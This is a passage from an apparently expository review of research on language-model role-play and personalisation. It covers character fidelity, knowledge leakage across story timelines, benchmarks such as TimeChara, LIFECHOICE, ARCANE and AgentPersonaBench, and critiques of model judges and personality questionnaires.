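| with MOA | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.85 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7, prompted | 4.82 | 0.59 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise their model's 21% lead over GPT-4o on RoleMRC, but they trained it on data from RoleMRC, and GPT-4o presumably had no such training. Even with fine-tuning alone, their model beat GPT-4o on RoleMRC's multi-turn measure, by 0.66 to 0.46. PersonaGym gives a fairer comparison because it supplied no training data. There, the Qwen model with MOA came close to the commercial models but did not overtake them. A Llama model of the same size scored 4.86 with MOA, slightly ahead of the commercial models.

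The new multi-objective weighting also contributes less than the paper's title suggests. On PersonaGym, adding the written thoughts and the stronger model's replies to plain GRPO raised the score from 4.34 to 4.70, and the weighting added another 0.05. It may matter more on other tests.

Liao and colleagues consider human assessment essential because model judges can be biased, so they compare some of the answers themselves. In one case, the model plays a 17-year-old who excels at robotics and has to explain neural networks to classmates. They find the fine-tuned model's answer too technical for that character and prefer MOA's, which opens with "Whoa, guys!" and jokes about robot brains. But a teenager who builds robots may not talk that way, so the reward for style may partly be rewarding stereotypes.

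The same experiments show that training on a few famous figures can prepare a model poorly for other personas. A Qwen model trained with a method like Character-LLM's scored only 2.16 on PersonaGym, whose personas are varied and mostly ordinary people. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method was not meant for such personas.

### Adapting to a user

Personalisation uses the same tools as role-playing, but with data about the user instead of a character. Chen and colleagues sort the material into profiles that describe the user directly, interactions that reveal preferences through behaviour, and background knowledge that helps the model interpret the other two.

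The simplest approach again puts a profile in the prompt. If the profile describes Daniel as a nurse who works night shifts and is training for a half-marathon, the model can avoid suggesting a run at seven in the morning, when he is going to bed. Profiles take little effort to set up and are easy for the user to correct. However, they go out of date, and people don't think to mention everything relevant.

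Retrieval adds records of a user's past activity to the prompt. When Daniel asks for help with a letter to his landlord, for example, the system can find his earlier letters and include them so that the draft matches his usual tone. LaMP, a benchmark introduced by Salemi and colleagues in 2023, tests this kind of adaptation with seven tasks that pair a request with things the same person wrote or rated before. In one task, the model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a product, and in another it writes a headline for a journalist's article. The score depends on how closely the output matches what the person chose or wrote. LaMP is therefore a good test of whether a model can pick up someone's habits but a weaker test of whether it helps them, since a journalist may want a better headline than their usual one.

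In TwinVoice, a newer test described in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, a model reads someone's history and a new situation, then picks which of four replies best fits that person. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. As with digital copies, this task is closer to role-playing than to personalisation.

A third option is to train a small module for each user. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the main network unchanged. For a large parameter matrix *W* in the network, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the system uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapting two matrices the size of *W* in each of a model's 32 layers takes about 8 megabytes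 per user, while a full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes.

The module can capture habits that no single past message shows, and it takes up no room in the prompt. But it does little for a user with no history, and it is harder to inspect than a written profile. It also works only with the network it was trained on, so the company has to retrain every module when it replaces the main model.

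Systems can also learn from a user's reactions. Chen and colleagues describe a method by Shaikh and colleagues that needs fewer than ten samples of a person's work. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and treats the person's samples as better than the model's attempts.

The survey distinguishes offline learning, which retrains the system at intervals, from online learning, which updates it as new data arrive. Offline methods lag behind when a user changes. Online methods keep up, but they must pick out a few meaningful signals from a lot of noise. For example, someone who buys toys for a nephew in December has not necessarily developed an interest in toys. A character in a finished novel poses neither problem, because the evidence about them is complete and fixed.

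### Long histories, scarce data and copyright

All three 2024 surveys treat long histories as an obstacle, and they were a severe one for the models the surveys covered. Character-LLM worked with 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, so it dropped the start of longer interviews. Some commercial models now accept a million tokens or more, enough for several novels or years of a person's email.

Putting the whole book in the model's context eases one problem that retrieval handles badly. A trait such as reluctance to accept help may show only across dozens of small incidents, none of which would stand out in a search. A model with the full text can connect them, but it may still miss the pattern, because a model that accepts a long text does not necessarily use all of it well. Processing a novel for every reply is also slow and expensive. A full novel also gives the model the ending, which is a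 problem when the user wants to talk to the heroine as she is in chapter three. In 2026, *ACTOR* still addresses how to organise a character's actions in time, and one of its test cases requires a model to follow a long transformation.

Data on characters have become much less scarce. Character-LLM covered nine figures in 2023, Ditto about 4,000 in 2024 and CoSER nearly 18,000 in 2025. Coverage is uneven, though. CoSER averages 23 characters per book, many of whom must be minor figures with little dialogue. Wang and colleagues add that combining sources with very different styles can make the characters less distinct.

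Good data on real individuals remain harder to find. Among the datasets that Chen and colleagues list, LiveChat has over 1.3 million exchanges but covers only 351 people, all of them streamers on the Chinese video platform Douyin. Because streamers are performing for an audience, their talk may be a poor guide to how people write in everyday private correspondence. The most useful records are private, and larger collections of fictional characters can't replace them.

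The copyright problem has eased least. The best sources for characters are novels, scripts and anime, and Wang and colleagues say that unclear ownership often prevents researchers from releasing what they build from them. ChatHaruhi's data, for instance, are available for research but not for commercial use. Longer context windows don't help, because a developer needs permission to put a novel in a prompt, just as they do to cut it into scenes.

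Having a model write the dialogue avoids copying an author's text, but Lu and colleagues point out that models trained to imitate GPT-4 are subject to OpenAI's terms of use. Ditto avoids both problems by combining encyclopedia articles with dialogue that the model writes for itself, but its characters' knowledge is limited to what is in those articles and the model's earlier training.

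## What it means to play a character faithfully

All these methods aim at character fidelity, which is how closely a model's output matches the intended character. In *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen and colleagues divide it into four layers: linguistic style, knowledge, personality and thought. Suppose a railway company offers Ines Carrow, the lock-keeper of 1911, a well-paid job in a ticket office. Her dry way of answering is linguistic style, and her worry about what would happen to Bishop the mule draws on knowledge. Her suspicion of the offer comes from her personality, a lasting pattern of feeling, thinking and behaving. Thought is what goes through her mind as she weighs this particular offer, including her decision.

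Chen and colleagues call style and knowledge superficial and the other two layers deeper. Style and knowledge are easier to imitate because a model can copy them from text. It can take the tone from a few sample lines in the prompt and the name of the mule from a stored passage. But no passage describes what Ines would do about the ticket office, so the model has to infer that from how she has behaved elsewhere.

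A language model can easily include what a character knows, but a faithful portrayal also has to leave out what the character doesn't know. This is harder because the model's training data covers far more than any character would know.

### Knowing too much

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "character hallucination" in 2023 for cases where a model shows knowledge or abilities its character would not have. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, a character hallucination can involve a true statement. A model playing Shakespeare hallucinates in this sense if it correctly explains that the Second World War began with the invasion of Poland. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that can still write computer code while playing Socrates.

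When a model playing Shakespeare talks about a later war, or one playing Socrates talks about code, the error is easy to spot because the knowledge comes from the wrong century. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler error, in which a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school names Ginny Weasley as his wife. Harry doesn't marry her until years later. This answer would spoil the story for a reader halfway through the series, and fans who write new stories set in the fifth year need a Harry who doesn't know how things turn out.

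To measure the problem, Ahn and colleagues chose 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. GPT-4 Turbo extracted scenes from the books and listed who was present in each. The researchers used these scenes and lists to generate 10,895 interview questions set at 219 points in the stories. Each question comes with a note of what the character should know at that moment. A model judge uses the note to mark the answer right or wrong. In a check on 300 answers, the judge was more accurate with the note than without it.

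The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that were consistent with what the character should know, on a sample of 600 questions.

| What the question is about | Example | Prompt only | Reasoning in steps | Steps plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event still to come | First-year Harry: who is your wife? | 46.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| An event the character missed | Hermione: did you see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak? | 74.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
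| An event the character saw | Ron: the same question | 90.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| The past in general, sometimes with a false premise | First-year Harry: how did you get into Slytherin? | 65.5 | 68.5 | 79.5 |
| All questions | | 64.5 | 82.2 | 87.5 |

GPT-4o failed on more than half the questions about events after the chosen moment, even though its prompt included an instruction not to mention them. Ordinary retrieval can make this worse. GPT-4 Turbo's score on such questions fell from 46.5% to 33.5% when the system could fetch passages from anywhere in the series, and rose to 50% when the researchers blocked the later chapters.

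One remedy is to split the reasoning into steps. Before replying as Harry, the model identifies which book and chapter the question refers to and whether that scene is in his past or future. If it is in the future, the program adds a warning to the prompt not to answer the question or reveal later events. If it is in the past, the model checks whether Harry was there, and the program adds a different warning if he was not.

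GPT-4o could evidently withhold later events once a separate step had flagged them, but it was bad at noticing them while also playing the part. The method depends on the model correctly identifying where a scene falls in the story, and weaker models gained less from it. GPT-3.5's score on future events rose only from 29% to 47.5%. Ahn and colleagues had picked series that language models know well, so models might find it harder to place scenes from a little-known novel.

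GPT-4o's score for matching the character's personality fell slightly, from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. Ahn and colleagues explain that an answer has less room for personality when the character professes ignorance, and that the judge seemed to favour answers that revealed more. All these scores come from 2023 and 2024 models, which developers have since replaced.

### Deciding as the character would

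A model can avoid revealing the plot and still fail to predict what its character would do next. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with LIFECHOICE, a dataset of 1,462 decisions from 388 novels (Chen and colleagues' survey lists 1,401). GPT-4 used literary experts' commentaries to find the decisions and wrote four options for each. Ten students removed poor questions.

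One item concerns Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*, a former convict who has become a respected mayor under a new name. He learns that a court is about to convict another man in his place. The options are to keep silent, urge the man to run, confess, or look for a legal loophole, and the correct answer is to confess. The item also says that Valjean has already adopted the girl Cosette, which in the novel he does only after the trial. The students' checks missed this error.

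The preceding chapters were usually too long for the models to handle directly, so Xu and colleagues condensed them into a profile containing a description of the character, passages retrieved from those chapters, or both. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 scored 26.1% when given only passages that shared words with the question, and 35.7% when given only passages chosen by comparing vectors. It scored 55.2% with an expert's description alone, and adding the passages chosen by comparing vectors raised that to 62.9%.

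The near-chance result also suggests that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the plots. This is reassuring because *Les Misérables* is one of the samples, even though the researchers say they left out the most popular books.

CHARMAP, their own method, added another five points, bringing the score to 67.95%. It addresses the retrieval problem in the example of Ines's drowned brother, where the passage that matters doesn't resemble the question. The model first picks out the episodes in the description that bear on the decision, and the program then searches for passages resembling those episodes. In the paper's example, the question is what Jaime Lannister, a knight in *Game of Thrones*, will do about an invading army of the dead. The description mentions his travels with Brienne, a woman of strict honour, and a search based on that finds a passage about loyalty and a promise.

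Human readers with the original text chose correctly 92% of the time. People who had only the CHARMAP profile scored 74.8%, and GPT-4 scored 68.1% in the same comparison. Most of GPT-4's gap to 92% therefore came from what the profile left out, and much less from its reasoning about the profile.

The January 2026 survey quotes a score of 93.47% for the CoSER model on LIFECHOICE, slightly above the human readers' score. Interpreting that result requires knowing what material the model received. GPT-4 reached 96.9% when Xu and colleagues supplied the character's motive along with the CHARMAP profile, but a motive can reveal the answer. The motive supplied for Valjean explicitly includes his decision to turn himself in.

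### Showing the right stage of a life

LIFECHOICE tests a model on one decision at one moment, but a character may answer the same question differently over the course of a long novel. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether a model's answers change along with the character.

One study describes a character's development as a set of arcs. Each arc follows one value, motive or relationship through several phases, and each phase covers a range of chapters. On one arc, Harry Potter moves from "punitive justice" in the first book to "empathic forgiveness" in the fifth. The researchers then put the same situation to the model at every phase, such as a former bully getting in touch after ten years to ask for help. In the reference answers, the early Harry refuses, a later one hesitates and the last agrees.

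The full dataset has 570 arcs for 87 characters in 19 novels. The main test used five novels whose arcs human readers had checked, with 1,754 situations for 25 characters. Some situations come from the book, others are new events in the same world, and the rest take place outside that world. A model judge compares each answer's action and reasoning with the reference for that phase and scores it out of 100. It also compares all the answers to one situation to see whether they change in the right direction.

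DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest untuned model in the study, scored 52.4 when given only the character's name and the chapter. A prompt in TimeChara's format did no better (52.1), perhaps because controlling what a character knows doesn't show how the character has changed. A profile in LIFECHOICE's format raised the score to 57.7, and the character's arc up to the current chapter raised it to 62.4. All six models got their best overall score with the arc.

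The arc's advantage depended on the situation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it added only 0.5 points over the best alternative in scenes from the book, where retrieval can find the original passage. It added 5.2 points in new events within the story's world and 7.7 in situations outside that world, such as a user asking Anna Karenina about a problem at the office.

Song and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this result. The same automated process produced both the arcs and the reference answers, so a model that receives the arc gets help from the source of the answer key. In a further experiment, they cut the arc down to the trait's name and the current phase's number and label. Two of the three models they tried did almost as well with this as with the full version. But a label such as "empathic forgiveness" is close to an instruction for how to treat the bully. Like the warnings in TimeChara,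 the experiment shows that models can act on a character's situation once it is spelled out for them. It is weaker evidence that they can work it out from the story.

Training on the novels set aside for that purpose helped too, raising the score of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from 50.0 to 68.2 when the model also had the arc. Some of this gain is to be expected, because the last step of training rewarded the same qualities that the test measures in single answers. Two of three judges scored the final version lower than the version before that step on whether its answers changed properly over the story. The main comparison covers only six open models, so it doesn't show how well the leading commercial systems would do.

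### More than one faithful answer

Readers who remember Harry in the fifth book mainly for his temper may doubt that he would help his old bully. Song and colleagues accept that their account of a character is not the only defensible one. Chen and colleagues similarly say that, in tests generally, a reply can differ greatly from the reference answer and still be reasonable. They therefore consider multiple-choice questions especially suitable for testing a character's thinking, because nobody has to judge an open-ended reply.

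Fixed options make a test like LIFECHOICE easier to mark, but the correct option is still whatever the novelist wrote. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Valjean agonises all night over whether to confess. If he had kept silent so that he could rescue Cosette, the novel would have been different but still believable. The test therefore measures whether a model can predict the author's choices, which is a reasonable proxy for understanding the character as long as those choices follow from what came before.

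Ines Carrow is an invented character, and the only text to check her portrayal against is her short description. If she takes the job in the ticket office, a critic can object that this doesn't fit her distrust of the railway, but can't call it false. Playing an invented character faithfully means respecting the description and staying consistent with whatever the model has added to it.

A chatbot's imitation of a real person can be accurate or inaccurate, although the user may care about something else. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, asked 16 people aged 22 to 50 to talk to chatbots imitating a relative or friend who had died. Each participant briefly described the person, then spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips") and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the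 tulip"). GPT-4 wrote the replies, which a researcher lightly edited and passed on by hand.

Participants judged the chatbots mainly by whether they sounded like the person they were imitating. One man's chatbot correctly referred to his stepfather's background but called the man "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used, according to HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026). He told the researchers that he couldn't get back into the conversation afterwards. A woman noticed that her chatbot used Spanish endearments her grandmother never used, but she carried on. Another participant was struck by an unprompted question: "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?"

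Most participants found the first-person version more convincing, but one woman thought the third-person version was closer to her grandmother. Her grandmother used to talk at her without waiting for a reply, and the narrator's long descriptions happened to resemble this.

In Chen and colleagues' scheme, much of this is style, the layer they call superficial. Although style can be easy to imitate in general, it could decide whether the portrayal worked at all for these users, because a daughter or a stepson knows the exact words to expect.

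Manning and colleagues conclude that emotional fit mattered more to participants than factual accuracy, but their study gives this only limited support. It was small, with one session per person, and the chatbots worked from only a short description, so they had few facts to get right. The researchers didn't plant false memories to test whether participants would object. Participants also asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they couldn't tell whether those answers were accurate or invented.

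An invented answer can do harm for that reason. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), a blog post, describes a case from a Fudan University study of 26 people who had talked to simulations of people they had lost for at least a month. One woman showed a photograph to a chatbot playing her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The scolding tone was just as she remembered, but she could not remember the scarf. She asked the researchers whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

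## How role-play is measured

A model playing a character can get the character's voice, knowledge, personality or choices wrong, and a test that detects one of these failures may miss the others. Researchers mostly score role-play by comparing replies with reference answers, asking another language model to judge them, setting multiple-choice questions, or asking people for ratings.

### Four ways to score a reply

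The oldest method counts the words a reply shares with an answer someone wrote in advance. ROUGE-L, one such measure, uses the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order. Suppose the railway company offers Ines the ticket office, and the reference answer is "I'd not leave the lock for any railway." The reply "I'd leave the lock for any railway" has seven of those eight words in order, so it scores about 0.93 out of 1 despite meaning the opposite. "They can keep their ticket office" sounds like Ines but scores 0. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a role-play test from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes such scores as easy to compute and stable but too crude to capture long-term consistency or adaptation to context.

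A model judge doesn't need a reference answer. It reads a description of the character, the conversation and a list of criteria, then gives marks. The judge in *PingPong* (2024) must first explain its assessment with quotations from the conversation, then mark consistency with the character, entertainment and fluency. *RoleMRC* (2025) asks its judge for a yes or no on narrower points, such as whether the character answered what it could and refused the rest. It gives the judge no reference answers, so that an error in one cannot affect the verdict. However, the judge has to know the character. Shao and colleagues compare their test to an audition, in which the judge must understand the part deeply to choose the best performer. If the character is invented, the judge has only the description to go on.

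Multiple-choice tests can be scored without judgement once someone has written the answer key. RoleEval, which Wang and colleagues describe in their January 2026 survey, has 6,000 questions on 300 characters, in Chinese and English. LIFECHOICE uses the same format for questions about characters' decisions. These tests can miss a model's failure to write in character, because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A model could correctly predict that Valjean will confess but write the confession in a voice unlike his.

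Human raters can notice almost anything, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Researchers often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five people familiar with role-play rated 450 items, each a plain sentence that a model had rewritten in a character's voice. Alpha was 0.608 for whether the rewrite kept the meaning, 0.561 for whether it sounded natural and 0.545 for whether it was usable. Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.667. Some of the disagreement between a model judge and human raters may therefore come from the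 humans.

### What model judges reward

*TRACE Bench* identifies two faults of model judges that matter especially for role-play. In "criterion entanglement", fluency, length or drama influences the judge's score for fidelity to the character. In "evaluation blindness", the judge has to score something that never came up. If a user only asks the character Ines about the weather, the conversation contains no evidence of her devotion to Bishop the mule, but a fixed scoring form still requires a score for it.

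Averaging a judge's scores can favour the wrong reply, even when the judge scores each criterion separately. Suppose a user asks Ines what she thinks of the railway. One reply is "The railway is a marvel of our age, and I welcome the prosperity it will surely bring to us all." The other is "Never on time and never sorry. Ask Bishop." The scores below are invented and use *PingPong*'s three criteria, each out of ten.

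| Invented example | In character | Entertaining | Fluent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The railway is a marvel of our age…" | 4 | 9 | 10 | 7.7 |
| "Never on time and never sorry…" | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.3 |

The polished reply wins, although Ines distrusts the railway and would never say it.

Wang and colleagues claim that real judges give high marks to fluent replies that violate the character's description. They cite a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, but that paper is mainly about how well models write profiles of fictional characters, so the claim needs better support. Ahn and colleagues noticed a related bias in TimeChara, where the judge seemed to prefer answers that revealed more.

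The most detailed evidence comes from *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether judges can tell which character is speaking. Each model read two turns of human-written dialogue, was told who spoke first, and had to identify the second speaker from four or five candidates with detailed profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and most scored between 40% and 60%.

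In one example, the model has to identify who is replying to Harry Potter. Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, then speaks. The person who answers calls him Harry and says he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. The correct answer is Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave him only a 10% chance and Hermione 75%, because the tone seemed too measured for Ron. It relied on the style of the reply and overlooked the clue that Harry had just been thinking about Ron.

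Twenty university students averaged 90.8% on a different sample, but this comparison probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. Zhou and colleagues kept only passages for which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right character no more than 50% confidence. They then drew the human sample from passages that DeepSeek-R1 had answered incorrectly with high confidence. They call this choice conservative because the cases were difficult, but passages that are difficult for a model may be easy for a person.

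Two ByteDance models fine-tuned on role-play data were worse judges than the models they were based on. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to judge better, so the newer models of 2026 may have narrowed the gap.

*PersonaEval* shows that judges can misread a character by relying on style, but not that they prefer a fluent reply to a faithful one. Researchers could test for that preference directly by giving judges pairs of replies like the two about the railway and counting how often they choose the fluent one.

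### What 122 studies measured

The wide choice of measures makes studies hard to compare. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chaoran Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review that tries to bring some order to them. Unlike the four general surveys, it describes its search method. A search of four databases for work from January 2021 to December 2024 returned 1,676 results, or 1,573 without duplicates, and 122 remained after screening. The abstract gives the number of papers reviewed as 1,676, but the findings are based on the 122.

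The team recorded three things about each study. It sorted what researchers specify about an agent into six attributes: activity history, beliefs and values, demographic information, psychological traits, skills and expertise, and social relationships. It sorted the tasks into seven kinds: simulating individuals, simulating a society, opinion dynamics, decision-making, psychological experiments, educational training and writing. Finally, it grouped the measures into seven families:

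| Family of measures | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Performance | How well the agent does the task |
| Psychological | Traits and emotions, of the agent or of people using it |
| External alignment | Match with real people or known facts |
| Internal consistency | Match between the agent's description and its behaviour |
| Social and decision-making | Negotiation, conflict, effects on a group |
| Content and textual | Quality, style and variety of the text |
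| Bias, fairness and ethics | Stereotypes, extreme or unbalanced content |

The resulting guideline has two steps. A researcher first lists the agent's attributes and looks up the families of measures that earlier studies used most often for each one, usually the top three. The researcher then does the same for the task. Chaoran Chen and colleagues advise repeating both steps as the design changes.

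This procedure recommends commonly used measures, which may not be the ones that work. Suppose a college wants a simulated pupil for trainee teachers, and describes her as a twelve-year-old from a poor district who struggles with fractions. The relevant attributes are demographic information and skills, and the task is educational training. For this combination, the guideline recommends every family of measures except the social and decision-making family and the bias family. It would not prompt the college to check whether the pupil is a stereotype, even though her description makes that an obvious risk.

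Chaoran Chen and colleagues illustrate the guideline with two cases. The measures used for the generative agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 fit it well. A project on simulated people in a virtual world mainly measured whether they arrived, how long they took and how well their election strategies matched, and a reviewer criticised its lack of quantitative experiments. The cases show how to apply the guideline, but two examples can't establish that following it makes evaluations more accurate.

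The review also excluded agents that mainly serve as chatbots, so its advice is more useful for simulating voters than for offering conversations with fictional characters.

### Scoring longer performances

CharacterEval is a Chinese role-play test from 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, it contains 1,785 dialogues with 77 characters from novels and scripts, and scores replies on 13 measures of conversational ability, consistency, appeal and personality. A reward model, CharacterRM, was also trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give. CharacterRM's scores correlated better with human judgement than GPT-4's did. But reward models tend to work poorly on characters or criteria unlike those in their training, so a new kind of character may require more human ratings.

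In CharacterEval, the model responds to existing dialogue. PersonaGym, also from 2024, chooses settings that suit a persona and generates questions set in them. It might ask a beekeeper what she would do at a crowded market. *TRACE Bench* notes that PersonaGym's questions do not adapt to what the conversation has left untested. PersonaGym's scale may also not separate models well near the top, since both GPT-4o and Liao and colleagues' small Llama model scored close to the maximum.

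*TRACE Bench* uses a model that chats as an ordinary user while privately working through a checklist. Its 200 character profiles produced 5,498 checklist items, about 27 each. If the conversation has not yet revealed whether the character Ines distrusts the railway, the simulated user might offer to buy her a train ticket. Free conversations from another benchmark covered only 73.74% of the key points on checklists of this kind, compared with 99.91% for the *TRACE Bench* method. The high figure is expected, since the method was designed to complete the checklist. The lower figure is more informative because it suggests that a judge of free conversation often has to score points that never came up.

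In *PersonaArena* (May 2026), Shi, Lian and colleagues put the model being tested in a scene with other characters. They built 1,000 personas of ordinary people from public blog posts, replacing private details. For each run, they sampled ten personas and wrote a situation for each, with two or three supporting characters played by another model. That model also managed the scene and could end it once the main character had shown enough of their background, personality, values, interests and experiences.

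Three model judges then score the performance on eight measures. When they disagree substantially, each submits its reasons and evidence to a fourth model, which sets the final mark. Shi and colleagues found that the panel's overall correlation with human ratings was 0.683, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, achieved 0.669, so the panel added very little. They say the panel agreed more closely with people on all eight measures, but their table shows this for only four. On immersion, for example, Qwen3-32B's correlation was 0.725 and the panel's was 0.670.

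Shi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on their highest-scoring scenes. Its average score rose by about 28%, overtaking GPT-4.1's. The model may have become better at role-play, or it may have learned to produce what these judges score highly, since their scores were used to select the training scenes. Only a test with different judges, ideally human ones, could distinguish between these explanations.

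### Whether a persona changes actions

These tests mainly examine what a character says, but a model could talk convincingly about being vegan and then order a beef lasagne. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a persona affects a model's choices as well as its words.

They put a trait such as veganism into a profile with hundreds of other details and gave the model an everyday task that never mentions it. For the vegan, the task is choosing dinner, and it comes in four forms:

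- In the survey, the model answers three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat. Guessing would produce three vegan choices one time in eight.
- In the chat, a scripted assistant keeps suggesting animal products, and a model judge checks that the persona refuses them.
- On the web, the model orders from a mock restaurant site, and a program inspects the order.
- In the app, the model does the same by looking at the screen and clicking in a desktop program.

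The full test has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Ordinary code performs nearly four-fifths of the checks, which largely removes the problem of judges who prefer good prose. The table shows task pass rates for some of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Survey | Chat | Web | App | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.3 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
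| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.7 | 46.9 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.2 |

The best models usually acted on their personas without a reminder, but they made some mistakes. When setting up a new phone for someone sceptical of social media, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated the phone correctly but installed photo-sharing and public feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, which scored lower overall, chose an encrypted notebook and a weather app.

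Huang and colleagues compared six OpenAI models on 140 tasks that existed in all four forms, to see whether success in one form carried over to the others. GPT-6 Astra passed 80.0% to 89.3% of the tasks in each form but only 64.3% in all four. A good survey result is an unreliable guide to what a model will do in an app, especially for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% of the tasks as surveys but failed 31% of those same tasks in the app, and it passed only 37.9% in all four forms.

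Chance explains part of this inconsistency. When Huang and colleagues repeated identical tests on two models, pairs of runs agreed on 74% to 92% of tasks, so some results that seem to depend on the form would have changed anyway.

Models also did worse when a task tested several traits together, such as a programmer's habits of writing no comments, indenting by two spaces and avoiding error handling. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of tasks with one trait and 40.8% of those with several. Huang and colleagues say that handling several traits strains a model's attention, but later concede that their data don't establish this. A model that kept each of three unrelated traits 72.1% of the time would keep all three only 37% of the time (0.721³), even if combining them caused no difficulty.

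The test also leaves open how consistent a realistic person should be. A vegan who orders meat has broken a rule, but a football fan can choose a film one evening without breaking any. Without data on how often real football fans do that, a perfect score could indicate a caricature. More than half the tasks involve interests of this kind.

### Giving a model a personality test

Psychologists usually measure personality by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. A Big Five questionnaire covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers 4 to "I am talkative" gets 4 points for extraversion. "I am quiet" is a reversed item, so an answer of 4 counts as 6 − 4 = 2. The person's extraversion score is the average over many such items.

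InCharacter, published in 2024, adapts such questionnaires for role-play by turning their statements into interview questions, which the character answers in its own words. Wang and colleagues applied 14 psychological scales to 32 characters and report that the best agents matched the expected personality in up to 80.7% of cases. The expected personality is the one people attribute to the character, so the figure measures agreement with their impressions and provides little evidence of whether the character would act accordingly.

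In Tseng and colleagues' survey, prompts usually gave a model the intended Big Five traits but hardly changed its Myers-Briggs type. The difference between the tests may help explain this. The Big Five gives a score on each scale, while Myers-Briggs sorts people into types. If a prompt raises a model's extraversion from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, the Big Five score shows the change, but a test that classifies every score above 3 as extraverted gives the same type as before.

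Results may also depend on which models are tested. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found that questionnaires gave reliable and valid results for some models under particular prompts, and were able to shift the scores in a chosen direction. The evidence was stronger for larger models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions, so a study of smaller or less heavily tuned models could easily find that prompts have little effect.

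Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, doubt that personality test scores mean the same for a model as for a person. They found that models often agree with both a statement and its opposite. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" averages 3 for extraversion, because the second answer is reverse-scored. This looks like moderate extraversion but may only reflect a tendency to agree. When the researchers prompted models to adopt different personalities, the answers also did not separate into the five independent traits that psychologists find in people. A questionnaire validated on humans would therefore need to be validated on models before it was used to describe them.

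*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers to questionnaires about themselves did not reliably predict their behaviour in other tasks. Assigning a persona changed the answers in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour.

*AgentPersonaBench* reports more favourable results. On its tasks involving Big Five traits, the typical model passed 64% of the surveys, 79% of the chats, 77% of the web tasks and 72% of the app tasks, so it showed the trait at least as often in its behaviour as in its survey answers. There were only 58 such tasks, and they differ from those in the 2025 study, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the gap between description and behaviour is not a fixed property of language models. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, or it may depend on how clearly a task calls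 for the trait.

Models have a recognisable manner even when nobody assigns them a persona, which also complicates measurement. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a press release of November 2026, describes a study in which Körner, Osterholz and Egloff questioned seven models ten times each in German and compared their self-descriptions with those of 70 people. The models' answers were fairly stable and described a more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable personality than the people's answers did. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, were already old, and the study didn't test whether the models' behaviour matched their answers.

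The researchers also asked ten people and six chatbots to infer the writers' personalities from the texts. The chatbots rated the human writers higher than the human raters did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. A model judge that scores a character's personality could also give higher scores than people would.

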